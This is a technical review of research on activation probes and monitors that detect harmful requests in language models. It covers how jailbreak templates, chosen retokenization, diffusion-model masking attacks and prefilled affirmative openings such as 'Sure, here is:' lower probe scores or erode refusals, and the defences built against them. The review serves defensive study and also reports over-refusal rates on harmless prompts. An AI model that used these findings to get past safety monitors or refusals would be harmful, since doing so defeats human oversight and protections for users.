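For Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden state *h* has 4,096 numbers. The matrix W_1 reduces them to 64 weighted sums, ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, and W_2 turns the results into scores for "safe" and "unsafe". The 64 sums are a bottleneck because the verdict depends on the hidden state only through them. In a test of probes that predict harmful answers directly, a linear probe had an F1 score of 84.2, this design scored 85.4, and a version with 4,096 sums scored 86.2.

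The training data were built more carefully than Safe Transformer's. The harmful requests come from SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 kinds of unsafe instruction. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a harmless request with the same sentence structure. For example, a request to list household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became a request to list homemade desserts for a friend's party. The shared structure makes it harder for the probe to succeed by recognising a style of writing. Questions from a reading-comprehension dataset brought the total to about 11,000 instructions.

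Han and colleagues found that letting the model write a few tokens made compliance easier to predict but harmfulness harder to detect, so they recommend probing for harmfulness at the end of the prompt and for compliance three tokens into the answer. Both probes work better in deeper layers.

If the product passes 0.5, the software replaces the model's output matrix with a second version trained on refusals that include explanations. The output matrix turns the top layer's hidden state into vocabulary scores, so the swap affects only the last step and the hidden states computed so far remain usable. With the refusal matrix always on, Llama complied with 2.3% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests but answered only 36.5% of XSTest's harmless ones. When the probes determined which matrix was used, it complied with 6.6% and answered 62.5%. The original model complied with 58.1% and answered 73.5%.

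The SORRY-Bench figure overstates the system's performance because the researchers trained both the probes and the refusal matrix on that benchmark. When they trained the refusal matrix on a different benchmark, compliance rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. The probes also raise many false alarms. Averaged over four models, they wrongly predicted a harmful answer for 21.4% of XSTest's prompts and 9.7% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval. For example, they flagged a question about bombing the enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3 and another about killing a mosquito.

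In one of the misses, the harmful request was the last of three tasks, after an explanation of quantum computers and a programming exercise. Han and colleagues suspected that reading only the final token loses information from earlier ones, but they suggested this to explain the false alarms on XSTest.

### The same requests inside jailbreak templates

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested the harmfulness reading on disguised requests. The study used the published SafeSwitch probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained equivalent probes for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. The harmful test requests came from the part of SORRY-Bench held out from training. The study ran each probe on these requests first unchanged, then inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench, which surround a request with role play or other misleading instructions.

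| Share flagged by the probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The first two rows use the same underlying requests, so the templates must account for the difference. On other collections of plain harmful requests, the probes flagged over 99% of AdvBench and at least 96% of HarmBench.

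These figures measure detection, not how often jailbreaks succeed. The model may still refuse a missed jailbreak by itself, but if it doesn't, SafeSwitch can't help. If the harmfulness probe gives 0.17, the product of the two probes' scores can't exceed 0.17, even when the compliance probe gives 1.

### Why a lower threshold or a wider probe doesn't fix it

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the disguised requests but also raise more false alarms on XSTest. The missed jailbreaks that Doda examined most closely had average scores between 0.12 and 0.17, so the threshold would have to fall far below 0.5 to catch most of them. The study doesn't report false positive rates at such low thresholds, but they would be at least as high as the 23% to 36% at 0.5.

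Another possible cause is the bottleneck, since 64 sums might be too few to capture the relevant information. Doda therefore trained probes with up to 1,024 sums. Detection of the disguised requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama, barely changed for Mistral (86.9% to 87.6%) and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo. Mistral's best result, 91.9%, came at 512 sums, but its rate showed no clear trend as the number of sums increased.

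The geometry of the hidden states helps explain this. A probe responds only to changes that affect at least one of its weighted sums. If a probe looked only at the first of three numbers, an attacker could change the other two freely. Doda took the average final hidden state of the missed jailbreaks, subtracted the average for harmless training prompts, and called the difference *d*. The share of *d* that the probe can register is

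E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

where Πd is the part of *d* that affects the probe's sums. This share was 3.5% for Llama, 2.4% for Mistral and 3.2% for OLMo. For the difference between plain harmful requests and harmless ones, it was 9.0% to 12.6%. A random direction among 4,096 would score about 64/4,096, or 1.6%, so the probes are nearly blind to what sets the missed jailbreaks apart from harmless prompts.

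A probe that computed more sums could detect more directions. But the training data contain no requests with these templates, so training doesn't push the weights towards directions that matter mainly for such requests. Adding jailbreaks to the training data would probably help with familiar templates, but Doda didn't test this.

The study also found that the probe caught the jailbreaks whose final hidden states still resembled those of plain harmful requests. This result fits the same explanation but is partly true by construction, because the probe's own outputs determined which jailbreaks counted as caught.

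### Scores at earlier tokens

A templated prompt might open with rules for a role, state the harmful request in the middle and end with instructions about format. Doda ran the same probe at every token of such prompts to see where its score changed.

In 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks, software could find the exact tokens of the original request. In all 279, the probe's score passed the threshold somewhere within the request. The highest score within the request averaged 0.998 for Llama and Mistral and 0.946 for OLMo. By the last token of the prompt, the average score had fallen to 0.174 for Llama, 0.168 for Mistral and 0.121 for OLMo. When the harmful request was the whole prompt, the score at the last token averaged at least 0.889.

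One plausible reason is that the last hidden state has to help predict how the answer begins. When a long template surrounds the request, the beginning may depend more on the role and the format than on the request. The probe's training prompts ended with the request.

The simplest fix would be to take the highest score at any position, a method called max-pooling. It flagged 100% of the jailbreaks on all three models, but also 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts. For Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as in the harmful requests.

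This also weakens the evidence from the embedded requests. If the probe reaches 0.998 somewhere in nearly any short question, a score of 0.998 within a harmful request doesn't show that the probe detected the harm. The probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores at other positions may mean little. A method fitted to whole prompts gives stronger evidence that the information is present earlier in the prompt.

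### Scoring the whole sequence

Doda's alternative compares the full sequence of hidden states with the sequences typical of harmful and harmless prompts. It first reduces each hidden state to 64 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the training data vary most. It then uses hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as switching between unobserved conditions, each with its own typical range of values. Each model here has two conditions, neither with an assigned meaning.

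One hidden Markov model learns from plain harmful requests and another from harmless ones. For a new prompt with reduced states z_1 to z_T, the score is

s = (1/T) · [log p_harm(z_1, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z_1, …, z_T)]

A positive score means the sequence fits the harmful model better. Suppose a 200-token prompt has a log probability of −18,000 under the harmful model and −18,040 under the harmless one. The difference of 40, divided by 200, gives a score of 0.2. Dividing by length makes prompts of different lengths comparable and keeps one unusual token from deciding the result, as it can with max-pooling. The threshold comes from the training data alone, without any jailbreaks or XSTest prompts.

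| Share flagged by the sequence model | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jailbreaks | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Jailbreaks that the probe missed | 94.4% | 89.8% | 94.5% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence model therefore caught more jailbreaks than the last-token probe and raised fewer than half as many false alarms on XSTest. The 64 numbers also retain more of what distinguishes the missed jailbreaks than a probe's bottleneck does, although the bottleneck has just as many dimensions. They capture 11.5% of the direction *d* for Llama and about 30% for the other two models.

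These results are impressive for a method that never saw a jailbreak template in training, but the test lacks an important control, harmless requests inside the same templates. XSTest's prompts are short questions, while the jailbreaks are long and strangely worded, so a method that flagged anything long and strange would also do well. Doda found mostly weak to moderate correlations between prompt length and score within each test set, from −0.03 to 0.48, but this doesn't rule out a difference between the sets. A service whose users write long role-play prompts for fun would need to know how many of those prompts the method flags.

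It is also unclear how much token order matters. The score is an average over the prompt, and token order affects it only through the switching between two conditions. A plain average of the hidden states might work nearly as well, but the study doesn't compare them. Doda presents the method as a way to diagnose the probe's failures, not as a finished detector, and didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it.

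### The same text in different tokens

A prompt can defeat a last-token probe without any template. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one fixed way, but the vocabulary allows many other splits because most words can also be built from smaller tokens. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) studied what happens when a model receives the same text split into different tokens, in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*. An attacker can choose the tokens when using an open-weight model or a service that accepts token IDs, but not through an ordinary chat window.

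A linear probe was fitted at the last token of OLMo-2-7B's chat template to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It correctly classified all 63 held-out harmful requests when they were tokenized normally. When the requests were split into tokens at random, its accuracy fell to 60.3%. When the splits were chosen to make the model comply, accuracy fell to 31.7%, meaning the probe classified more than two thirds of the harmful requests as harmless.

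The attack damaged the safety signal more than random splits did, and not simply because the model lost track of the text. A second probe, which sorted the harmful requests into six topics, fell from 76.2% to 58.7% under the attack, about the same as with random splits. When the researchers added a refusal direction back to the hidden states during 80 successful attacks, the model refused 78.7% of the requests. The refusal mechanism therefore still worked, but the altered tokens weren't activating it.

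Wolf and colleagues then applied what they call consistency training, which fine-tunes the model to treat a prompt with unusual splits as the original model treats the normal version. They repeated the attack on each trained model and applied the original probe without refitting it. The training raised the probe's accuracy to between 79.4% and 98.4%, depending on the training objective, and lowered the attack success rate from 40.0% to between 2.0% and 3.8%.

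The training data had to include harmful requests, because training on harmless ones alone left the probe's accuracy under attack at 33.3%, hardly better than before. Protection against other attacks varied with the objective. One raised the success rate of BEAST, an attack that adds a string to the request, from 65.5% to about 82%, while another lowered it to 45.5%. The probe results come from a single model.

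### Reading answer positions before the answer exists

An attacker can disguise a request, but the attack succeeds only if the answer is harmful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Align in Depth* that harm should therefore be easier to recognise in the answer than in the prompt. Unlike an ordinary language model, a diffusion language model has hidden states for the answer before it starts writing.

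A diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions, called masks, and fills them in over many steps, often several at a time. Each position can draw on text before and after it. The model computes a hidden state for every blank from the first step, so a probe can read the hidden states at the answer's positions before they contain any words.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) fitted two linear probes to such models, using 2,048 requests, half of them harmful. One probe reads the average hidden state over the prompt, and the other reads the average over the blank answer positions. On LLaDA-8B, the average attack success rate across nine attacks was almost the same for the prompt probe (11.3%) and the answer probe (11.6%), but the probes failed on different attacks.

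DIJA, an attack designed for diffusion models, mixes blanks into the prompt. It succeeded 97.1% of the time without a defence, 63.4% with the prompt probe and 6.3% with the answer probe. PAIR, which keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 1.7% of the time with the prompt probe but 30.0% with the answer probe.

The researchers' detector, ReFuse, combines the two probabilities:

s = λ·p_prompt + (1 − λ)·p_answer

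ReFuse refuses a request when *s* reaches a threshold. The weight λ and the threshold were chosen on held-out data that contained none of the test attacks. In an invented example where both are 0.5, a disguised request that scores 0.15 on the prompt and 0.95 on the answer positions gets a combined score of 0.55, so ReFuse refuses it. The prompt score alone would have been too low to trigger a refusal.

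ReFuse lowered the average attack success rate from 63.3% to 3.3%. Refusing whenever either probe raised an alarm lowered it to 3.7%, but also made the model refuse 20.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 15.6% for ReFuse and 12.2% for the undefended model.

The answer probe seems to measure whether a request is harmful more than whether the model will refuse it. Its median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that the model answered and 0.008 for harmless requests that it refused. The model refused only 22 harmless requests, though, and some of them scored above 0.9.

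In the same study, Hazimeh and colleagues replaced the linear probes, which read an average over tokens, with small transformers that read every position separately. At the same XSTest refusal rate of 15.6%, attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time with the transformers and 3.3% with the linear probes. Averaging may therefore lose little in diffusion models, but this may not hold for Doda's models, where early tokens can't draw on later ones.

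On Dream-7B, another diffusion model, ReNeLLM succeeded against ReFuse 87.2% of the time, compared with 14.4% on LLaDA-8B. ReNeLLM hides a request inside a story, a table or a piece of code. An adaptive version of PAIR that could see ReFuse's score obtained a harmful answer for 11.1% of its goals after nine rounds of rewriting. The researchers didn't test attackers who can compute how each change to a prompt would move the score. Their "prefill" attack adds "Sure, here is:" to the prompt rather than the answer, so it doesn't show how the answer probe would respond if an attacker had already filled in some of the answer's blanks.

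## What prefilling changes inside the model and what it leaves alone

A disguised request can lower a probe's score at the last token of the prompt. Prefilling can't, because an ordinary language model reads from left to right. At layer ℓ, the hidden state at position *i* depends only on the states at positions 1 to *i* in the layer below:

h_i^ℓ = f_ℓ(h_1^(ℓ−1), …, h_i^(ℓ−1))

If the prompt, including the assistant header, has *n* tokens, the attacker's text starts at position *n* + 1 and does not affect the calculation at earlier positions. A probe at position *n* therefore gives the same score with or without that text.

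The monitoring software still has to read the right position. After prefilling, the last token of the model's input is one the attacker wrote, so a monitor that always reads the last token will read the attacker's text. Prefilled text can also change activations at earlier positions in components that attend in both directions, such as Safe Transformer's encoder, and in diffusion language models.

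A model can comply with a request even when its hidden states clearly mark it as harmful. In July 2026, Kwon studied how this happens, mostly in small models.

### Refusals disappear while the harmfulness score stays high

Kwon fitted a linear probe at the last prompt token, using harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The attack started each answer with a short affirmative opening. Kwon then counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases.

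| Model | Refused without prefilling | Refused with prefilling | Average harmfulness score of requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% | – |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% | 0.96 |

Harmless requests averaged between 0.04 and 0.12 on the four smallest models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly (AUROC 1.00). Most answers without a refusal phrase did comply with the request. In a sample of 50 from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 contained no refusal, and 45 of those gave coherent harmful content.

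Prefilling can't change the score, so its stability is expected. But the experiment also shows that the compliance doesn't come from a weak harmfulness signal, because the requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with scored about as high as the ones it refused without the attack.

The signal seems to have some influence when the attack is weaker. When Kwon tried a less committal opening on 70 harmful requests, the model refused 41 and complied with 29. Among these requests, the harmfulness score predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. The effect is modest and the sample is small, but the result suggests that a strong opening overrides a signal that otherwise affects refusal.

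### Where in the answer the refusal is lost

To find out where the refusal is lost, Kwon changed the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B while it was under attack. Kwon first replaced the hidden state at the start of the answer with an average state from harmful prompts, and the model went back to refusing 100% of the requests. An average state from *harmless* prompts had the same effect. Replacing the whole state disrupts the attacker's opening, so we can't conclude anything about harmfulness from this result.

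Adding only the harmfulness direction is a gentler change, and it restored refusal far more often than adding random directions did. Kwon then varied where in the answer to add it. The 22 positions tested were the four prefilled tokens and the next 18 that the model generated.

| Where Kwon added the direction | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| All 22 positions | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
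| Opening token only | 9% |

The "first half of the answer" here means 11 tokens. A full answer may run to hundreds, and the experiment doesn't show what a later change would do. The control, which doubled the strength in the second half, rules out the explanation that the first half worked only because it received more of the added signal.

Kwon also found that the direction had to be added to the attacker's own tokens. When Kwon added it only to tokens the model had generated, at most 3% of the refusals came back. The method restored refusal for 86% of requests after a one-word opening, but for only 6% to 12% after a long opening that promised detailed help.

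The next experiment used the model's own refusals. Kwon averaged the hidden states over the early generated tokens, once without prefilling and once with it, and took the difference:

d = s_plain − s_attack

This difference came from 260 requests. Adding it to the early generated tokens for 100 other requests restored refusal in 74% of cases, compared with 0% for random directions of the same size. The rate was 78% when it was added to the whole answer and 13% when it was added only to the first token. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. On Phi-3-mini, the same method restored refusal in 69% of cases, compared with 2% for random directions.

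These effects are much larger than those of the harmfulness direction, but less surprising. Without prefilling, the model's first tokens are an apology, so *d* contains whatever the model computes while apologising. Adding *d* is a little like putting the apology back in numerical form. The result confirms that the early tokens can determine whether the model refuses, but it doesn't explain why the attacker's prefilled words lead it to comply.

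### Ordinary continuation

There are two plausible explanations. The prefilled words might suppress a safety mechanism, which would start working again once they lost their influence. Or the model might just be continuing the text, as any language model does.

To test this, Kwon blocked or reduced attention from the early generated tokens to the prefilled ones. The model exponentiates attention scores and then normalizes them into weights, so adding ln(1 − λ) to a token's score multiplies its weight by 1 − λ before normalization. Setting λ = 1 blocks attention to the token, and λ = 0.5 halves its weight. Blocking attention to the prefilled tokens raised refusals from 3% to 24% and lowered the share of answers with harmful instructions from 51% to 18%. Halving their weight had no effect, and neither did blocking attention to them later in the answer.

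The control removed attention to other tokens in the prompt. Choosing these at random would have been an unfair comparison because formatting tokens receive far more attention than the prefilled ones, so Kwon chose tokens that together received about as much attention as the prefilled text. Removing attention to those tokens left refusals at 1% and harmful instructions at 50%.

The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B has had no safety training, so it has no trained refusal for an attack to suppress. Removing attention to the prefilled tokens still lowered its rate of harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. On the 7B base model, the rate fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control. Prefilled text steers a base model in much the same way as a chat model, which suggests that both are simply continuing the text they are given.

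Safety training mainly affects what replaces the harmful continuation. When the compliant wording lost probability, 24% of that probability went to refusal words in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. But refusals don't always return. On the 7B chat model, removing attention to the prefilled text eliminated harmful instructions, while the refusal rate stayed near its level under attack (20% compared with 24%). Kwon ran the full set of experiments only on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, so larger models could differ in other ways too.

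### What the immunity doesn't cover

In Kwon's tests, the probe flagged every harmful request under attack and none of the harmless Alpaca ones. The attack doesn't change the probe's input, so these results reflect the probe's usual accuracy on easy data. Kwon therefore claims that the probe is immune only to attacks on the answer. Jailbreak templates, added strings and encoded requests change the prompt itself and can lower the probe's score.

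Even a plainly worded harmful request can get a low score if its phrasing is unfamiliar. The probe averaged 0.97 on AdvBench's harmful requests but only 0.49 on XSTest's, just below the 0.5 threshold. It also flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts. When Kwon added a second source of harmful requests to the training data, the average score for XSTest's harmful prompts rose to 0.89, but the false positive rate rose to 64%.

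The attacker's text can't raise or lower a prompt-side probe's score, so the probe also misses a harmful opening attached to a harmless request.

### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Kwon's results fit earlier evidence that models compute harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025) reports that chat models refused harmful requests much less often when the researchers deleted the formatting tokens after the request. The researchers suspected that the refusal forms at those tokens.

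One study compared the model's hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last formatting token. At each position, it checked whether the model's mistakes lay closer to a cluster of harmful requests that the model refused or a cluster of harmless requests that it answered. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster at the instruction token, but closer to the harmless cluster at the formatting token. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

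Position alone doesn't prove that the harmfulness and refusal signals do different things, since adding either direction to the hidden states can make a model refuse. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* therefore uses a test in which the two directions should give different results. The researchers described a request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. In the example on the paper's slides, the request is to make a cake, and the model answers "No". It switches to "Certainly" when the harmfulness direction is added, but still answers "No" when the refusal direction is added.

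The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that sounds like a refusal. The bomb example is better evidence. The model normally answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No", which literally means that making a bomb is harmless. The direction seems to promote negative words whatever the question is.

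One reader on LessWrong objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. In their reply to questions about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers largely accepted this. They called "refusal direction" a functional name and said the direction may only make the model produce refusal words, so a refusal reading may be more superficial than its name suggests.

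The separation between harmfulness and refusal can help detect harmful requests. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* introduces Latent Guard, a detector that classifies requests by the cluster their activations fall into at the instruction token. The paper reports that on Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model.

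The harmfulness and refusal directions look more separate at some layers than at others. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. *HARC* found that in Llama-3.1-8B they were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular around layer 27. The general pattern appeared in five model families.

A low cosine between two directions can also occur when the features are not separate. Kwon found a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions on XSTest, and at first took it as a sign that refusal depends on a separate feature. But many of the refusals in that data were responses to harmless prompts with alarming words, which pulled the refusal direction towards alarming vocabulary. When Kwon varied harm and vocabulary independently, refusal depended mostly on harm, and Kwon withdrew the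 claim. The test with the harm question is therefore better evidence of separation than the angle between the directions.

*HARC* uses the separation to fine-tune a model so that harmful requests activate both directions together, at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The training reduced the average success rate of four jailbreaks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B. All four worked through the user's messages, so the result doesn't show how the trained model handles prefilling.

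Prefilling does not change either prompt-side reading, because the instruction token and the header both come before the attacker's text. A refusal reading at the header can therefore predict refusal even when the model is about to comply. The reading was right about the model's disposition at that point, but the attacker's text then changed the outcome.

### Following both scores through the attacker's text

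Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked harmfulness and refusal from the assistant header through the prefilled tokens and into the model's own text. They scored both with word lists instead of labelled examples, using words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" for harmfulness and words such as "sorry" and "cannot" for refusal.

To find the matching directions inside the model, they used a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in a hidden state at one layer affects the final layer, at that position and later ones, averaged over ordinary text:

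J_ℓ = E[∂h_t′^final / ∂h_t^ℓ], with t′ ≥ t

The researchers used this average to translate each word list into directions at layer ℓ. They measured how strongly a hidden state pointed along a direction (*c*) and compared the result with harmless conversations:

z = (c − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for harmless text at the same kind of position. A score of 0 is the average for harmless text, and a score of 2 is two standard deviations above it.

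Yang and colleagues applied the same affirmative opening to 572 harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B. The attack succeeded on 383 and failed on 189. The average scores at layer 19 were as follows.

| Score | Outcome of the attack | Start of prefilled text | End of prefilled text | While the model generates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal | Failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
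| Harmfulness | Succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness | Failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In successful attacks, the refusal score fell by more than half over the prefilled text, then kept falling almost to the harmless average. The harmfulness score fell much less. The researchers call this refusal-state erosion.

The last column is the least informative about refusal, because a failed attack usually ends in an apology, and a score built from apology words will be high while the model writes one. The first column is better evidence. Every request had the same opening, so the gap between 2.16 and 1.57 must come from the requests. The attack failed more often on requests that started with a stronger refusal signal.

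Harmfulness at the header didn't show this pattern. It averaged 3.80 for successful attacks and 3.38 for failed ones, so the model was slightly more likely to comply with requests that scored higher. Like Kwon's results under a strong opening, this suggests that harmfulness at the prompt poorly predicts whether prefilling will work.

The harmfulness score also fell sharply between the header and the first prefilled token, from 3.80 to 1.55 in successful attacks. A score taken on a prefilled token partly reflects the token itself, so this drop doesn't show that the attack erased the signal. Kwon found that forcing an irrelevant, harmless opening lowered a similar harmfulness score even more than the attack did. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by using separate averages for the header and the answer, but they don't report a comparison with an irrelevant opening.

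A harmfulness signal that persists in the answer might help a monitor catch prefilling. Mitra (2026) reported in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* that a probe on the first generated tokens stopped nearly all prefilling attacks. In November 2026, Mitra said that errors in the evaluation code leave those results unsupported.

### Restoring the refusal signal

J-Anchor is also a defence. It uses the header's scores, which the attacker's text can't change, to decide whether to intervene and how strongly. The software first takes the higher of the refusal and harmfulness scores at each of three layers. If their average is 0.75 or less, the model runs normally. Otherwise the software sets a target for the refusal signal:

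z* = ρ · max(z_refusal at header, z_harmfulness at header)

It then checks the refusal signal at every prefilled token and raises it to the target if it is too low. It does the same for the model's own tokens whenever the signal drops below its level at the header. In practice, each layer has several refusal directions, each with its own target.

Suppose a request scores 2 for refusal and 3 for harmfulness at the header (invented numbers). The target is ρ times the higher of these scores, so with ρ = 3, the setting for Llama, it is 9. If the refusal score at a prefilled token has fallen to 1, the software adds 8 standard deviations to reach the target. Because ρ is between 2 and 3, depending on the model, the defence raises the refusal score above its level at the header instead of only restoring what the attack removed.

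Yang and colleagues tested a short opening and a 500-token one, taken from another model's harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Short opening, before → after | 500 tokens, before → after | XSTest refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 7.6% → 7.6% |
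| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% | 12.0% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% | 6.0% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% → 3.8% | 90.7% → 11.5% | 4.0% → 5.6% |

The long opening is a hard test for defences that focus on the start of the answer. Qi and colleagues' method trains the model to turn from a harmful opening to a refusal. With this method, the short attack on Llama succeeded 0.3% of the time and the long one 60.1%.

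Removing the harmfulness score from the target raised the success rate of the long attack on Llama from 0.3% to 44.4%, probably because some requests have a strong harmfulness score but a weak refusal score at the header. Without the rule that leaves low-scoring requests alone, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%.

The researchers also pushed the hidden states in random directions. On Llama, 49.5% of the short attacks still succeeded, so the refusal directions clearly matter there. On Gemma, random directions cut attack success to 0.3%, almost as low as J-Anchor did. Gemma's results may therefore be due in large part to general disruption, the same problem that Kwon found when replacing whole hidden states. The Jacobian lens may also not be essential. The researchers tested a simpler direction, the difference between average hidden states for harmful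 and harmless requests. With it, only 1.3% of short attacks and 4.5% of long ones succeeded on Llama, though the researchers tuned its settings separately.

The measured increase in refusals of harmless prompts depends on the judge. On OKTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Gemma's refusal rate rose from 22.7% to 26.7% with WildGuard as the judge, and from 3.0% to 11.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

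J-Anchor is weakest when the header reading misses the harm. The researchers tested this with Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns. Crescendo adapted its messages to the defended model, and the researchers added a 500-token opening to the final answer. J-Anchor cut attack success on Qwen3.5-4B from 89% to 14%. The defence switched on in 84 of the 100 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful answer. It never switched on in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer.

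## Reading the assistant header in mid-answer

The assistant header comes before the answer, so a reading taken there misses harm that only becomes clear once the model starts writing. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) address this by inserting the header again partway through the answer. The text then reads as if a new answer were about to begin, which is where chat models usually refuse, but the header now comes after everything the model has written so far.

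The method has two variants. In the rethinking variant, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted header. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it deletes them and the answer continues. In the probe variant, a linear probe reads the hidden state at one of the header's tokens, without the model writing anything extra. The software stops the answer if the probe flags that state. The probe has to be fitted once for each model, but rethinking needs no training. Neither variant changes the model's weights.

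Repeating the check matters because a single decision at the start loses its effect as the answer continues. Ma and colleagues forced the word REFUSE into their decision line and then prefilled the first few tokens of a harmful reply. In models without their additional training, a handful of these tokens removed most of the protection. The training made the protection last much longer in Llama but helped Qwen3 only a little. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to a language model's general tendency to continue text consistently. That tendency also keeps a harmful answer going once it has begun, and an inserted header interrupts the continuation.

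### One check in a 500-token answer

Suppose Llama-3.1-8B is writing a 500-token answer and the software checks it every 100 tokens. By the 300th token, the model has already processed the request and those 300 tokens at every layer. It stores part of this work, the keys and values that later tokens need when they attend to earlier ones, in what is called the KV cache. The third check then goes as follows:

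1. The software pauses the answer and starts a branch that shares the cache.
2. It appends the five tokens of Llama's header to the branch.
3. It runs the model on those five tokens only. Through the cache, they can attend to the request and to all 300 tokens of the answer.
4. It reads the hidden state of the token "assistant" at layer 15 and applies the probe, sigmoid(w·h + b).
5. If the probe flags the state, the software stops the answer. If not, it discards the branch and the model writes token 301.

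The main answer never contains the inserted header, so a check that raises no alarm leaves the answer unchanged. The five checks add 25 tokens of computation in the probe variant. Rethinking can add another 100 tokens, a fifth of the answer's length.

*Prefix Probing* (2025), which appends short test phrases to a prompt to detect harmful content, saves computation in the same way. The extra time and memory it needs grow with the number of appended tokens and hardly depend on the length of the text before them. Zhang and colleagues measured about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 MB of memory per check, so five checks would take about 125 milliseconds. A guard model of similar size took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 MB to read a 10,000-token answer.

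That comparison somewhat overstates the header probe's advantage, because a guard model can also keep a cache and read each token as it arrives. Even so, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, found that one such guard added 84% to 89% to the time per token when it ran beside a model of its own size.

Some harmful text can also reach the user between checks. More frequent checks reduce this but require more computation. With a check every 25 tokens, the probe variant would add about half a second to a 500-token answer, and rethinking could add 400 tokens.

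### Why the header works better than the last written token

To compare token positions for probing, Zhang and colleagues collected 33,000 answers, a third of them harmful. They cut each answer off at 500 tokens and took a reading every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 hidden states for training and 60,000 for validation. Probes on the inserted header classified more than 99.5% of the validation states correctly in model families including Llama, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. Always guessing "harmless" would have scored about 67%. Probes on the last written token did substantially worse than those on the header in all these families.

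How clear the signal was depended heavily on which token was inserted. The token that names the role, such as "assistant", usually gave the clearest signal, sometimes clearer than the end of the full header. Other formatting tokens from the header also worked well, as did the word "assistant" by itself, but a newline was far less effective. The benefit probably depends on what usually followed these tokens in training.

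Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, had already proposed that safety decisions depend too heavily on information gathered in the formatting between the request and the answer, which they considered a cause of vulnerability to jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues use the same concentration of information for monitoring. They also tracked several internal features associated with refusal in one harmful answer from Gemma 2. These features were nearly inactive throughout the harmful text, and their activation rose sharply at the inserted header. This is a single example, and the tool that identified the features was fitted to the base model instead of the chat version.

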